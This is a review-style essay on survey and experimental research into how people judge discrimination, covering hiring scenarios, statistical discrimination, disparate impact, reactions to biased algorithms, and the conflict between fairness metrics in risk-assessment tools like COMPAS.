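A sceptic can object that people go on buying products they describe as unfair, as when drivers renew their policies or shoppers return to the same websites. The sceptic would say that purchases show what people really accept, because answering a survey commits them to nothing. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call this possible gap a "fairness paradox", in which a person might condemn life insurance that rewards walking and then buy it because it is cheaper. They raise this as a question for further research and have no data on how often it happens.

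Kiviat replies that people can take part in a market without thinking it fair. Someone who needs a car to get to work has to insure it, whatever she thinks of the insurer's methods. She usually cannot see which data went into the price, so she cannot look for an insurer that ignores her credit record or her house number. Her purchase shows only that she preferred the policy to her alternatives, which may all have been worse.

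Erlei's experiments provide better evidence, because participants could see the practice and choose another store. When avoiding the discounting store was free, 86 percent of better-off buyers chose the store with one price. When it cost 3 cents, 40 percent did. The sceptic is right that many people will not pay to act on their objection. But many of those who stayed would probably have chosen the other store if it had been free to do so, so not everyone who stayed can be counted as approving. When the fee rose from 5 coins to 30, the discounting store's lost sales fell by only about a fifth, which suggests that those who did object were not easily deterred.

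The sums were tiny, and a buyer with a mortgage and a car loan might behave differently when the unfair lender is €200 cheaper. The experiments also concerned a discount for other people. No comparable test has shown how much drivers would pay to avoid an insurer that uses their house number, so the Dutch ratings are evidence only of people's opinions.

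## When people accept discrimination that the law forbids

Kuhn and Osaki's experiment tested whether an employer's reasons affect how people judge racial discrimination. In one of its eight scenarios, an employer turned away a black applicant to please his customers. US law gives an employer's reasons little weight, though malice can increase the damages he has to pay.

### Two applicants and four reasons

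Kuhn and Osaki registered their design and hypotheses in September 2020, before collecting any data. They then recruited respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each respondent read four short scenarios about a man called Michael or Andrew, who runs his own business and is hiring his first customer representative. He has two applicants, one black and one white, with equally good résumés, interviews and references. He hires the one of his own race, for one of four reasons. These are the versions in which he rejects the black applicant:

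| | Less justifiable | More justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Taste-based** | The black people he has met were polite and professional, but he did not enjoy dealing with them | Many customers say they do not like dealing with black people and might take their business elsewhere |
| **Statistical** | A neighbour once met a business owner who had trouble with some black employees | Experienced local business owners show him reliable statistics about trouble with many of their black representatives |

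The other four versions reverse the races, so a black employer rejects a white applicant. The labels "less justifiable" and "more justifiable" reflect the researchers' guess about how people would react.

Respondents rated each decision on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −3 ("very unfair") to 3 ("very fair"), with 0 for "neither fair nor unfair". The main results use only the first two ratings from each person.

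All eight decisions would be unlawful. Michael's business may be too small to be covered by Title VII, but the Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in employment contracts whatever the size of the firm.

### Which reasons made a difference

Economists usually distinguish between taste-based and statistical discrimination, but this distinction made no difference to respondents' average rating. Within each type, respondents rated discrimination about 0.93 points lower when the reason was less justifiable. On average, they rated using reliable statistics as slightly fair, and acting on the employer's own dislike or a neighbour's story as unfair. Their average rating for deferring to customers was not distinguishable from neutral.

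Respondents judged an employer who dislikes black people more harshly than one who relies on reliable statistics, by about 0.9 points. Taste-based and statistical discrimination still came out level when the researchers averaged the cases within each type, because respondents judged personal dislike about as harshly as reliance on hearsay, and deference to customers about as mildly as reliance on reliable statistics.

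Public opinion and the law therefore both object to an employer who discriminates out of dislike or because of gossip. But people are more accepting than the law when the employer acts on customers' wishes or accurate group averages. Customers' wishes are no defence to race discrimination, and the Los Angeles pension scheme was unlawful even though it relied on accurate averages.

The wide spread of answers suggests that the near-neutral averages reflect disagreement more than indifference. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.9, close to the 2.0 expected if respondents had chosen each of the seven answers equally often. Differences between scenarios account for only a small part of that spread. Kuhn and Osaki also report that 63 percent of their sample viewed discrimination against black applicants as unfair, so the experiment does not show that most Americans accept such discrimination.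 However, more than a third of the sample did not view it as unfair.

### Race and politics

Respondents judged the same decision about half a point more harshly when the rejected applicant was black. This difference came entirely from moderates and liberals, whose answers were very similar to each other. Conservatives rated the decisions as slightly more fair than unfair, whichever applicant was rejected.

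The law makes no such distinction between applicants. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames* that a white plaintiff has to meet the same standard of proof as a black one. Conservatives in the survey also judged discrimination the same way whichever group it affected, but they did not reject it as the law does. Moderates and liberals came closer to rejecting it, though their judgements varied with the applicant's race.

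The same asymmetry appears with sex. Feess, Feld and Noy (2021) used similar scenarios and found that people judged discrimination against women more harshly than discrimination against men, though the law forbids both. Theirs was the only other study Kuhn and Osaki knew of that had asked people how fair they considered discriminatory acts.

Kuhn and Osaki tested four explanations that they had registered in advance:

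| Model | What it predicts | What respondents did |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple utilitarianism:** people judge an act by its consequences and give more weight to gains for the poorer group | Harsher ratings when a black applicant loses, and no effect of the employer's reasons | Moderates and liberals were harsher, conservatives were not, and reasons mattered to all of them |
| **In-group bias:** people favour their own race | White respondents object more when a white applicant loses | White respondents as a whole objected more when a black applicant lost |
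| **Race-blind rules:** people apply the same rules to everyone | A bad reason lowers the rating equally for either race | It did, by 0.90 points for black applicants and 0.95 for white ones |
| **Belief-based utilitarianism:** people favour whichever group they believe has fewer opportunities | Beliefs about opportunity explain the political divide | They did not |

A model in which people apply race-blind rules accounts well for how the reasons affected ratings, since conservatives, moderates and liberals all rated the less justifiable versions lower by about the same amount. But the model cannot explain why moderates and liberals gave lower ratings overall when the applicant was black.

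The survey results did not support belief-based utilitarianism as an explanation of the divide, although conservatives and liberals do hold different beliefs. Respondents compared the economic opportunities of black and white Americans, again on a scale from −3 to 3. Liberals averaged −1.4, meaning that black people have fewer opportunities, and conservatives averaged −0.2, close to "roughly equal". If these beliefs explained the divide, conservatives who saw a large disadvantage should have judged as liberals did. But even conservatives who said that black people have much less opportunity rated discrimination against them at about +0.5 on average. People who thought black Americans have equal or better opportunities also objected less to discrimination against white applicants, whereas the model predicts that they would object more.

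After these tests, Kuhn and Osaki divided the sample into two groups. The first, 49 percent of respondents, consists of all the conservatives plus the moderates and liberals who thought black people had opportunities at least equal to white people's. The researchers call them Business Rights Advocates because they seem to value an employer's freedom to decide whom to hire. They call the other 51 percent Utilitarians because these respondents object more when the loss falls on the disadvantaged group. In the researchers' account, both groups also want the same rules to apply to everyone.

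The idea that the first group cares about employers' rights came from respondents' written explanations, which support it only weakly. Of the 128 people who called the last decision they read "fair" or "very fair", Kuhn and Osaki could classify the answers of only 39. Eighteen wrote that a business has to survive, nearly all of them about the employer with prejudiced customers. Fourteen said that an owner may hire whomever he likes. Seven defended the use of statistical information, although in almost half of these cases the information was only the neighbour's story. Someone who believes that an owner may hire whomever he likes also has no obvious reason to mind the owner's motives, yet the first group did mind them. The researchers present the two-group account as a provisional summary that they had not registered in advance, and other accounts could fit the same data.

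Even so, the respondents who mentioned employers' rights expressed a recognised political position. City Journal's *evaluating hiring discrimination*, a commentary on the experiment, notes that some libertarians and conservatives think civil rights laws infringe economic freedom and freedom of association, while some people on the left support hiring preferences for under-represented groups.

Those in the second group can find that their two values conflict, since judging discrimination against black applicants more harshly may not feel race-blind. The later scenarios reveal how they handled this, because two-thirds of respondents saw the race of the rejected applicant change halfway through. Members of the second group who had first judged the rejection of a white applicant were milder about the rejection of a black one than those who had judged black cases from the start. Kuhn and Osaki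 model the new rating as a compromise:

later rating = *α* × (rating they would have given with no earlier case) + (1 − *α*) × (rating they gave the other race)

An *α* of 1 means that people ignore the earlier case, and an *α* of 0 means that they repeat their earlier answer. The estimate was 0.49 for people who switched from a white applicant to a black one. If people who start with a black applicant give −1.5 and people who start with a white applicant give −0.5, those who switch from white to black would therefore give about −1.0. The estimate for those who switched the other way was 0.68. Both estimates are imprecise, but the data rule out 0 and 1 for the switch from white to black. A simple habit of repeating earlier answers is unlikely to explain the earlier case's influence, because the order in which people read the good and bad reasons had no such effect.

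### How far the ratings can be generalised

The sample differed from the American population. Seventy-one percent of respondents had at least a four-year degree, compared with 33 percent of American adults, and nearly three-quarters were between 25 and 44. More educated respondents gave higher fairness ratings whatever their politics, so the sample may overstate acceptance of discrimination. Liberals were also overrepresented, which would make the sample understate acceptance. Kuhn and Osaki reweighted the answers to match national figures for age, sex, race and education, and separately for political leaning, and the main patterns remained. Only about 74 respondents were black, too few to show reliably how black Americans judge these cases.

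The scenarios were also mild. Nobody acted from open hatred or lost an existing job, and the rejected applicant was never the better qualified of the two. The employer owned the business and bore the consequences of his own choice. The researchers expect people to judge hatred or a dismissal more harshly, and to be less protective of a manager in a large company.

The survey also did not ask whether Michael's decision should be legal. Respondents could think him unfair but not want the state to intervene, or excuse him for giving in to customers but still support a law that binds him and his competitors. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of discrimination, anti-discrimination law may exist to prevent harm or serve other public goals rather than to reflect what ordinary people think is wrong.

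In real life, people also have to guess an employer's motive. *(Mis)anticipated discrimination* (O'Leary, 2025) reports from a representative US survey that people systematically overestimate how much discrimination stems from taste. They may therefore judge real employers more harshly than participants judged Michael after reading that his statistics were reliable. Mistaken beliefs about other people are another reason not to treat Barr, Lane and Nosenzo's experiment with British students as evidence of what people themselves think is fair.

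### Decisions with real money

Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, observed what people do when they themselves can discriminate. Their 3,537 participants resembled the UK adult population in age, ethnicity and sex. The participants decided which workers would get a £2 bonus. The workers had earlier done the dull task of copying out lines of characters.

In a typical decision, a participant chose six workers from a pool of twelve split evenly between two groups, such as men and women. Participants saw how much work each group had done but not what any individual had done. They could say how many of the six should come from each group or leave the choice to a random draw. The researchers counted choosing more than three from one group as discrimination. Participants knew there was a 5 percent chance that one of their decisions would take effect.

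| | Men and women | Black and white workers | LGBTQ+ and other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups equally productive: participant treats them equally | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| One group 50% more productive on average: participant favours it | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| One group 50% more productive on average: participant treats them equally | 37% | 49% | 50% |

Participants earned nothing extra from these choices, so those who favoured the more productive group were not seeking profit. Gagnon and Nosenzo conclude that these participants wanted to reward merit, and were willing to judge it by group when they could not see individual merit. Most still gave one or two bonuses to the less productive group.

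In other rounds, participants could earn more by choosing workers from a particular group. When the groups were equally productive, about a fifth of participants did so and 75 percent gave up the extra money. When the more profitable group was also more productive, between 56 and 71 percent favoured it, depending on the groups.

The British participants distinguished sharply between taste and statistics, which only appears to contradict the American experiment. They had no prejudiced customers to please or gossip to rely on. They chose between acting on their own preference and acting on accurate figures, and American respondents also judged those two cases very differently.

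A larger difference is that hardly any British participants favoured white workers over equally productive black ones, whereas many American respondents tolerated an employer who did. This may partly reflect a difference between the countries, but people may also hold themselves to a stricter standard than they apply to others. Someone who would never reject an applicant for being black may still think Michael is entitled to.

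Not all the participants who treated the groups equally did so in the way the law would suggest. Across the three comparisons, 58 percent of them took exactly three workers from each group, and 42 percent chose the random draw. Gagnon and Nosenzo note that the draw is closer to UK and US law, which is meant to give people equal chances. With six workers in each group, both methods gave every worker a one-in-two chance of the bonus, but taking three from each group requires sorting people by race or sex.

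Other experiments support the finding that people object to discrimination based on personal taste. In *Social Preferences Over Taste-Based Inequality* (Cohen, Maltz and Ofek-Shanny, 2025), impartial participants treated inequality that stemmed from someone's taste as unfair, much like inequality due to luck and unlike inequality due to merit. There is less agreement about customers' tastes. In *Profit vs Morality*, respondents found it more acceptable to defer to customers' tastes than to discriminate on statistical grounds, whereas American respondents rated the two about equally.

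### The argument over accurate group averages

Many economists share the tolerance for reliable statistics. Kuhn and Osaki quote a review by Marianne Bertrand and Esther Duflo, according to which many economists would probably support allowing statistical discrimination even where it is now illegal. The case for it runs as follows:

1. An employer may try to hire whoever is most likely to do the job well.
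2. He cannot see this in advance, so he has to predict it from what he can see.
3. Among applicants who otherwise look the same, members of one group do the job well more often than members of another.
4. If he takes the group into account, he will therefore hire better workers on average, which also benefits his customers and the wider economy.
5. He bears no one any ill will, and he treats applicants with the same expected performance alike.
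6. His decision is therefore fair.

Suppose that 70 percent of applicants from group A would be reliable workers and 60 percent from group B. A hundred employers each have one applicant from each group, with equally good references. If they all toss a coin, about 65 of them get a reliable worker. If they all choose the applicant from group A, about 70 do, a gain of five reliable workers per hundred jobs. But a difference of ten percentage points between the groups has then led employers to give every job to group A and turn away every applicant from group B, including the 60 who would have been reliable.

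The third premise is harder to establish than it looks. In the survey, business owners show Michael reliable statistics about trouble with black representatives, but the scenario includes no figure for white ones. Without that figure he cannot know whether the two groups differ, yet respondents rated his decision as slightly fair. He would also need to know that any difference persists among applicants with equally good references, since references should reveal the lateness and absence that worry him. A defender can reply that referees are often too kind, so the group average is still informative. That may be true, but it needs evidence.

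An accurate average can also result from the discrimination it seems to justify. In O'Leary's theoretical model, people who expect discrimination consider their own identity when deciding whether to apply for a job. This can change who applies from each group, which gives employers a sound statistical reason to treat the groups differently. The fourth premise may hold for each employer separately, but the economy as a whole may lose if employers' own habits help maintain the difference between the groups.

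The main moral objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the fifth premise. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, imagines a well-qualified young woman whom employers hesitate to promote because women leave careers like hers more often than men do. She has never thought of leaving, and she protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" The employer may have his figures right and wish her no harm, but she objects that he owes her a judgement about herself.

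Taken literally, that demand would also rule out preferring graduates or applicants with good references. Hinsch accepts that everyone draws conclusions about individuals from group patterns. He thinks the problem is mainly how little information the employer uses. He doubts that a short list of protected characteristics can separate fair predictions from unfair ones, and does not think it obvious that an employer must ignore sex when it is only one of many predictors.

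A more modest version of the demand still holds, which is that an employer should make a reasonable effort to find out about each applicant before relying on a group average. Michael could telephone the referees and ask about punctuality, or offer a trial period. This version explains what is wrong with a lazy use of statistics, but it does not cover an employer who has made every reasonable effort and still faces a tie between applicants.

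Hinsch also argues that a single biased employer treats a woman unfairly but does not commit the specific wrong of discrimination, because she can easily find work elsewhere. Being rejected for the same reason nearly everywhere is far worse for her. This is a particular objection to using accurate statistics, because a true average is the same for every employer, while personal dislikes vary. If all employers use the average to break ties, the reliable applicant from group B loses every time, and nothing she does can change it.

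A defender of efficiency can still point to the five reliable workers whom employers forgo when they toss a coin, which may lower profits or raise prices. The question is whether employers and customers should each bear a small part of that cost or rejected applicants should bear a much heavier loss. When the characteristic is race, US law places the cost on employers, whereas the British participants, who had no legal rule to follow, were split almost evenly.

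But they were rewarding past work, not predicting future performance. O'Leary, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Sørensen (2025), in *Fair Discrimination*, registered an experiment on how the people who lose out react. They planned to pair up 4,050 participants and give the two people in each pair unequal budgets for an investment game. The participant with the smaller budget can then leave a separate fee evenly divided, at 50 cents each, or take 75 cents and leave the other with nothing. By varying the source of the inequality, the researchers can test whether people resent a disadvantage based on unbiased information, and whether they resent it more when another person chose to impose it.

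## Whether people see unintended harm as discrimination

Every employer in Kuhn and Osaki's survey chose between applicants by race. The Duke Power Company's diploma requirement applied to everyone but kept out a larger share of black people than of white people, which was unlawful whatever the company intended.

When a company's rule unintentionally keeps out black workers, people who think of discrimination as acting on a person's race will say the company has not discriminated, no matter how many workers the rule excludes. Others, who think of discrimination as a disadvantage that falls on one group, will say it has. Philosophers are similarly divided over whether discrimination is wrong because of the disrespect it shows or the harm it does, and *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?* (2025) notes that both camps claim that ordinary opinion supports them.

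### Intent and harm

In *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination*, Swim, Scott and colleagues (2003) varied intent and harm separately in four experiments on how men treat women. Participants were more likely to call a man's behaviour discriminatory when he intended it. When his intent was uncertain, they based their judgement on how much harm he had done. They were also more cautious about calling the man prejudiced than about calling his behaviour discriminatory, so they could call an act discriminatory without being sure of the motive.

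However, these experiments do not test a neutral rule. Simon, Moss and O'Brien (2017) point out in *Pick your perspective* that the "low intent" versions described benevolent sexism, such as a wish to protect women. A man who acts on that wish still treats women differently because of their sex, as Johnson Controls did when it kept fertile women away from lead.

In a study of race, Simon and colleagues gave 224 Americans, 119 white and 105 black, a news story about Terrence Washington, a black 17-year-old whom a shop cashier detained on suspicion of theft. The police found that he had stolen nothing. In one version, the cashier honestly thought Washington had pocketed something and followed store policy. In the other, the cashier did not want "another one of them" to get away with stealing. Washington's football team suspended any player who had an altercation with the police, so he missed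 either a quarter of one game or three whole games, depending on the version.

The cashier's intent affected both white and black participants' judgements of discrimination, but the length of the suspension affected only black participants' judgements. The researchers suggest that white people protect their group's image by relying on intent, which is hard to prove, whereas black people have reason to watch for either sign of discrimination. One could defend the white participants' judgements on the grounds that the team imposed the suspension, so its length is not evidence of what the cashier did. The law would not judge discrimination by the suspension's length either. A claim of disparate impact depends on how many members of a group a practice excludes compared with other people, and the story involves only one boy.

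In two further experiments, the researchers asked some participants to take a victim's point of view while they read about a discrimination lawsuit. White participants who did so saw more discrimination, while black participants' answers mostly stayed the same. But the white participants also saw more intent, so they may have read the facts differently without coming to believe that discrimination can be unintended.

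Black and white Americans also differ in larger samples. McElhattan, Nielsen and Weinberg (2017), in *Race and Determinations of Discrimination*, showed a nationally representative sample of 2,087 people short descriptions of workplace decisions about black employees. Black respondents saw discrimination more often than white or Latino respondents, who did not differ significantly from each other. Among people who saw discrimination, black and Latino respondents had more confidence in civil lawsuits than white respondents did, contrary to one hypothesis that people of colour would be more cynical about the law. Black respondents were also the most willing to tell a friend to contact a lawyer. Because these answers come only from people who saw discrimination, they do not show how many people would support a lawsuit over unequal effects that they would not call discrimination.

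*Group-based Differences in Perceptions of Racism* (Carter and Murphy, 2015), a review of this research, concludes that black and white Americans have different intuitions, on average, about which attitudes and behaviour count as racism. But PsyPost reports a Harvard study in which people rated tweets for racism, and a person's race did not reliably predict their ratings because people of the same race disagreed so much.

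### "Discriminatory but not morally wrong"

Some of this disagreement may be about what "discrimination" means. The word once meant the ability to tell things apart, as when an American reviewer in 1846 praised a Dr Palfrey for describing a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) asked in *Wrongful discrimination* whether people can still use the word without condemning anyone.

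They first studied large collections of text. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the adjectives that American writers most often put before "discrimination" were favourable ones such as "nice", "just" and "careful". From the 1860s "unjust" and "unfair" became the most common, and by the 1930s "racial" was replacing them. The researchers infer that the word itself had come to express disapproval, so writers no longer needed to add "unjust". The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 used "unjust discrimination" for charging railway customers different prices for the same service, so the phrase may also have faded because people argued less about freight rates.

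Evidence from recent writing is clearer. In online news since 2010, the adjectives that writers join to "discriminatory" with "and" are strongly negative. They average −0.51 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.11 for those joined to "selective".

The researchers then ran two experiments using a cancellation test. If a word only suggests something, a speaker can take the suggestion back without contradiction, as in "He owns a car, but it doesn't run". If the idea is part of the word's meaning, denying it sounds contradictory, as in "He is a bachelor, but he is married". Participants read a sentence such as "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong". They rated whether it was a contradiction, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). These are the averages from the second experiment, which had 1,256 participants:

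| The policy or behaviour is… | "…but it is not morally wrong" | "…but I mean this in a fully neutral way" |
|---|---|---|
| Racist, sexist or homophobic | 7.23 | 6.26 |
| Discriminatory | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| Unfair, disrespectful or offensive | 3.81 | 6.94 |
| Selective | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Unexpected, new or common | 1.80 | 1.90 |

In the first experiment, the average ratings for "discriminatory" ranged from 5.05 to 6.19. The lowest average, for calling someone's behaviour discriminatory but not morally wrong, was not reliably above the midpoint of 5.

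Willemsen and colleagues conclude that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology and that the descriptive use of "discriminatory" is "a thing of the past". Their results support a weaker conclusion. Nearly all fluent speakers should recognise a flat contradiction, yet the average answer was 6, only one point above the midpoint. The standard deviation was 2.9, more than the 2.6 expected if people had chosen each of the nine answers equally often, so many participants must have answered near one end of the scale or the other, and a good number evidently saw no contradiction. "Discriminatory" carries far more condemnation than "selective", but some people can still use it without condemning.

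The third row of the table is relevant to every survey of fairness. Participants did not accept that someone could call a policy unfair, disrespectful or offensive and mean nothing negative by it, but they mostly accepted that such a policy might not be morally wrong. The figure is an average across the three words, so the result for "unfair" alone could differ. Still, some of the Canadians who called the higher shovel price unfair may not have meant that the store did something morally wrong.

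Many respondents who are asked whether a diploma requirement is "discrimination" are therefore judging both whether the rule puts black applicants at a disadvantage and whether the company deserves blame for it. If someone sees the disadvantage but blames nobody, researchers may take her "no" to mean that she thinks the rule is harmless, or her "yes" to mean that she condemns the company. They can avoid this by describing the disadvantage in plain words and asking about blame separately.

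### Who can discriminate against whom

Degn (2023), in *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People*, asked separately whether an action was discriminatory and how wrong it was. Her 1,487 respondents matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each read one of eight short scenarios and answered both questions on the same screen. The scenarios covered hiring, taking part in an organisation, dating, and complaints and jokes at a school. Each situation had two versions, one in which a member of a majority acted against a member of a minority and one with the roles reversed.

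More than half of the respondents called the action discriminatory in all eight scenarios. This result counts against some scholars' claim that they follow ordinary usage when they define discrimination so that members of a minority cannot discriminate against the majority. The result is in line with the Supreme Court's decision in *Ames*. It is also compatible with Kuhn and Osaki's finding that moderates and liberals object more when a black applicant loses, since people can call two acts discriminatory and still think one is worse.

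The ordinary concept of discrimination covers more of private life than the law does. Parents who disapprove of an adult child's partner because of his race break no anti-discrimination law, yet most respondents were willing to apply the word "discrimination" to dating. Degn used a 50 percent majority as her test of ordinary usage, but she warns that a 51 to 49 result would start a debate about the concept rather than settle it.

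In all of these scenarios, someone acted against a person because of that person's group. Respondents who think that anyone can discriminate against anyone may still think that discrimination has to be intentional.

### Algorithms and motives

Software that ranks job applicants does not dislike anyone, so people's reactions to it should help to show how much motive matters. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based their main scenario on a recruitment program that Amazon developed and then scrapped. It had marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned women's clubs or colleges. In the scenario, a fictional company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers, because women get lower ratings than men at the first stage of selection. Half of the participants read that a human resources specialist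 gave the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. They answered on scales from 0 to 100:

| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| It, or the specialist, discriminated | 80 | 89 |
| It, or the specialist, was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice was the motive | 54 | 72 |
| I am outraged, angry and disgusted | 61 | 73 |

The first three rows come from a study of 230 people and the last from another of 770. In the larger study, the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for all of the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 had shown no clear difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people. Their other studies mostly support the result. Five replications, including cases of race and age discrimination, also found less outrage at the algorithm, though the difference was fairly small among 1,503 people in the UK. Participants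 were more outraged when the programmers were men at a company known for sexism, which suggests that they looked for a human motive behind the software.

Participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But under Title VII, an employer is responsible for its selection methods whether a person or a program applies them.

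The scenario had already described the company's record as "gender discrimination", so the high rating for "discriminated" is weak evidence that people recognise discrimination without a motive. The rating of 54 for prejudice also suggests that many participants attributed some motive to the algorithm. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. One researcher worked on both projects, but their results point in opposite directions.

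People can also be less outraged by an algorithm without thinking it fairer. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, one at a time, giving a prediction of whether each would repay and then the actual outcome. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the predictions were wrong about four of them. In the biased version all four were women, and they were the only women who repaid. In the unbiased version two were women and two were men.

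Participants rated the same predictions as less fair, by about a third of a standard deviation, when they were attributed to the model rather than the analyst. There was no clear difference until participants saw a mistake. In the biased version, the first mistake lowered the model's fairness rating more than the analyst's, but in the unbiased version both fell by similar amounts. Two participants who had seen the analyst wrongly doubt every creditworthy woman still wrote that the analyst was fair.

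The two experiments measured different reactions. People need someone to be outraged at, and a program is a poor target, but they can call its decision unfair without being angry at anyone. Participants also had different information. Bigman and colleagues told people that women had received systematically lower ratings, while Mok and colleagues left them to notice the pattern. Participants in the loan experiment may have assumed that an experienced analyst had good reasons that the applicant's profile did not show. With only about 45 people in each of its four versions, that experiment gives at best a rough idea of the size of these differences.

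### Explaining where the bias came from

An algorithm that learns from an employer's old decisions can directly perpetuate past injustice. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge such an algorithm more harshly once they know this.

The 716 American participants read about a company whose screening algorithm gave black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Some participants received no explanation of how the algorithm worked. Others learned that it had been trained on past human decisions, and a third group also read that it would repeat any bias in those decisions. Separately, half of all participants first read two paragraphs about past and present racial discrimination in American hiring.

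On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the fairness of the scores an average of −1.41. The explanations did not change that average, although people who read them did become more likely to believe that algorithms repeat human bias. The paragraphs about discrimination in hiring made no difference overall either, but only because they moved two groups in opposite directions:

| Average fairness of the scores | Did not read about discrimination in hiring | Read about it |
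|---|---|---|
| White participants | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All other participants | −1.56 | −1.17 |

The researchers had not expected minority participants to become less critical of an algorithm that disadvantaged black applicants. They suggest that reading about prejudiced employers made the algorithm look better by comparison. About 37 percent of the "other" group were black and nearly as many were Asian, so the figures do not describe black Americans in particular.

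People may still care whether an algorithm perpetuates past injustice. Ratings were already low, so they had limited room to fall. In addition, equally qualified people received different scores in the story, and that may have been enough for many participants to object, whatever the cause.

Although nobody in the story had meant to disadvantage black applicants, participants also agreed that the company should change how the algorithm worked, with an average of 1.95 on the same scale. They agreed less strongly, at 1.34, that the company should not use the algorithm for screening at all.

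### Rejecting liability or using another word

This evidence could mean that the public rejects liability for effects alone. In experiments, people consistently see more discrimination when harm is intended, white Americans in the Washington case took no account of the harm, and people were more reluctant to hold a company liable when an algorithm had discriminated. The evidence could also mean that people object to unintended harm, calling the practice unfair and wanting the company to change it, but reserve the word "discrimination", or at least their anger, for people who intended the harm.

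The second reading fits biased software better, because Lima and colleagues found that people wanted a remedy even though the story had no culprit. Title VII itself treats unintended discrimination less severely than intentional discrimination, so milder outrage doesn't show that the public rejects the law.

Duke Power's diploma requirement is a harder case. The AeonTech algorithm rated women lower than men, and the screening algorithm gave different scores to people with similar qualifications, but a diploma requirement treats black and white applicants without diplomas the same. So someone could object strongly to the algorithms and see nothing wrong with the requirement.

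People might also object to the diploma requirement for a reason that has nothing to do with race. Many of Kiviat's respondents disliked insurers and lenders using facts that seemed unrelated to driving or repaying a loan. They might likewise think it unfair to require a diploma for a job that people without one do well, even if the requirement excluded equal shares of black and white applicants.

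A survey could separate these possibilities by describing an employer who requires a diploma and randomly varying three facts:

1. The employer wants to keep black applicants out, or has not thought about race at all.
2. The rule excludes 66 percent of white applicants and 88 percent of black applicants, or 77 percent of each.
3. Employees with diplomas do the job better than those without, or no better.

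Each respondent would answer only one question. Some would say whether the rule is discrimination, others whether it is unfair, and others whether the law should make the employer drop it. The most informative comparison is between equal and unequal exclusion when the employer has not thought about race and the diploma makes no difference to the work:

| If the public… | "Discrimination" | "Unfair" | "The law should stop it" |
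|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects liability for effects alone | No more common when exclusion is unequal | May be more common | No more common |
| Objects to the harm under another name | No more common | More common | More common |
| Objects only to pointless rules | No more common | Equally common in both versions | Equally common in both versions |

The survey would need about as many black respondents as white ones, because an overall average could hide the kind of difference that Simon and colleagues found. The third fact would also show whether people accept an employer's defence. If far fewer respondents want to stop the rule when employees with diplomas do better work, they are applying something close to Title VII's business necessity test.

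## What people accept in an algorithm's inputs and outcomes

A diploma requirement is a single rule that anyone can read, but a program that predicts who will repay a loan or commit a crime may combine dozens of facts about each person. People can object to those facts, which are the program's inputs, or to how its decisions affect different groups.

### Three measures of a fair outcome

Suppose a program labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and judges release only the low-risk ones before trial. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to test whether such a program treats two groups fairly, including these:

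- Demographic parity means that judges release the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that the program makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless defendants it labels high-risk, and its false negative rate is the share of future offenders it labels low-risk.
- Equal predictive value means that, among defendants labelled high-risk, the same share of each group would reoffend.

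These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group would reoffend. In an example with 100 defendants in each group, 50 in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend. The program labels 50 people in group A high-risk, 40 of them correctly. The table shows how the program could label group B to satisfy each measure.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, demographic parity |
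|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future offenders labelled high-risk | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless people labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Released | 50% | 68% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Predictive value of the high-risk label | 80% | 50% | 80% | 36% |

With equal predictive value, a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person in group B. With demographic parity, judges jail 32 harmless people in group B to match the release rate in group A.

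Other numbers would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its future offenders whom the program labels high-risk, and *f* the false positive rate. The program then labels this share of the group high-risk:

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups and *p* is not, the two shares match only when *t* = *f*. The label is then unrelated to whether someone would reoffend, and its predictive value is simply *p*, which differs between the groups. So when base rates differ, no program that labels anyone high-risk can satisfy all three measures. Even a perfect program would fail demographic parity, because it would label 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. An imperfect program usually has to give up equal error rates or equal predictive value as well, because predictive value, *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), rises with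 *p* unless *f* is zero.

This conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates among 10,000 defendants and found the program biased against black people. The developer pointed instead to the program's predictive value, which was similar for black and white defendants, so both sides could be right about the figures.

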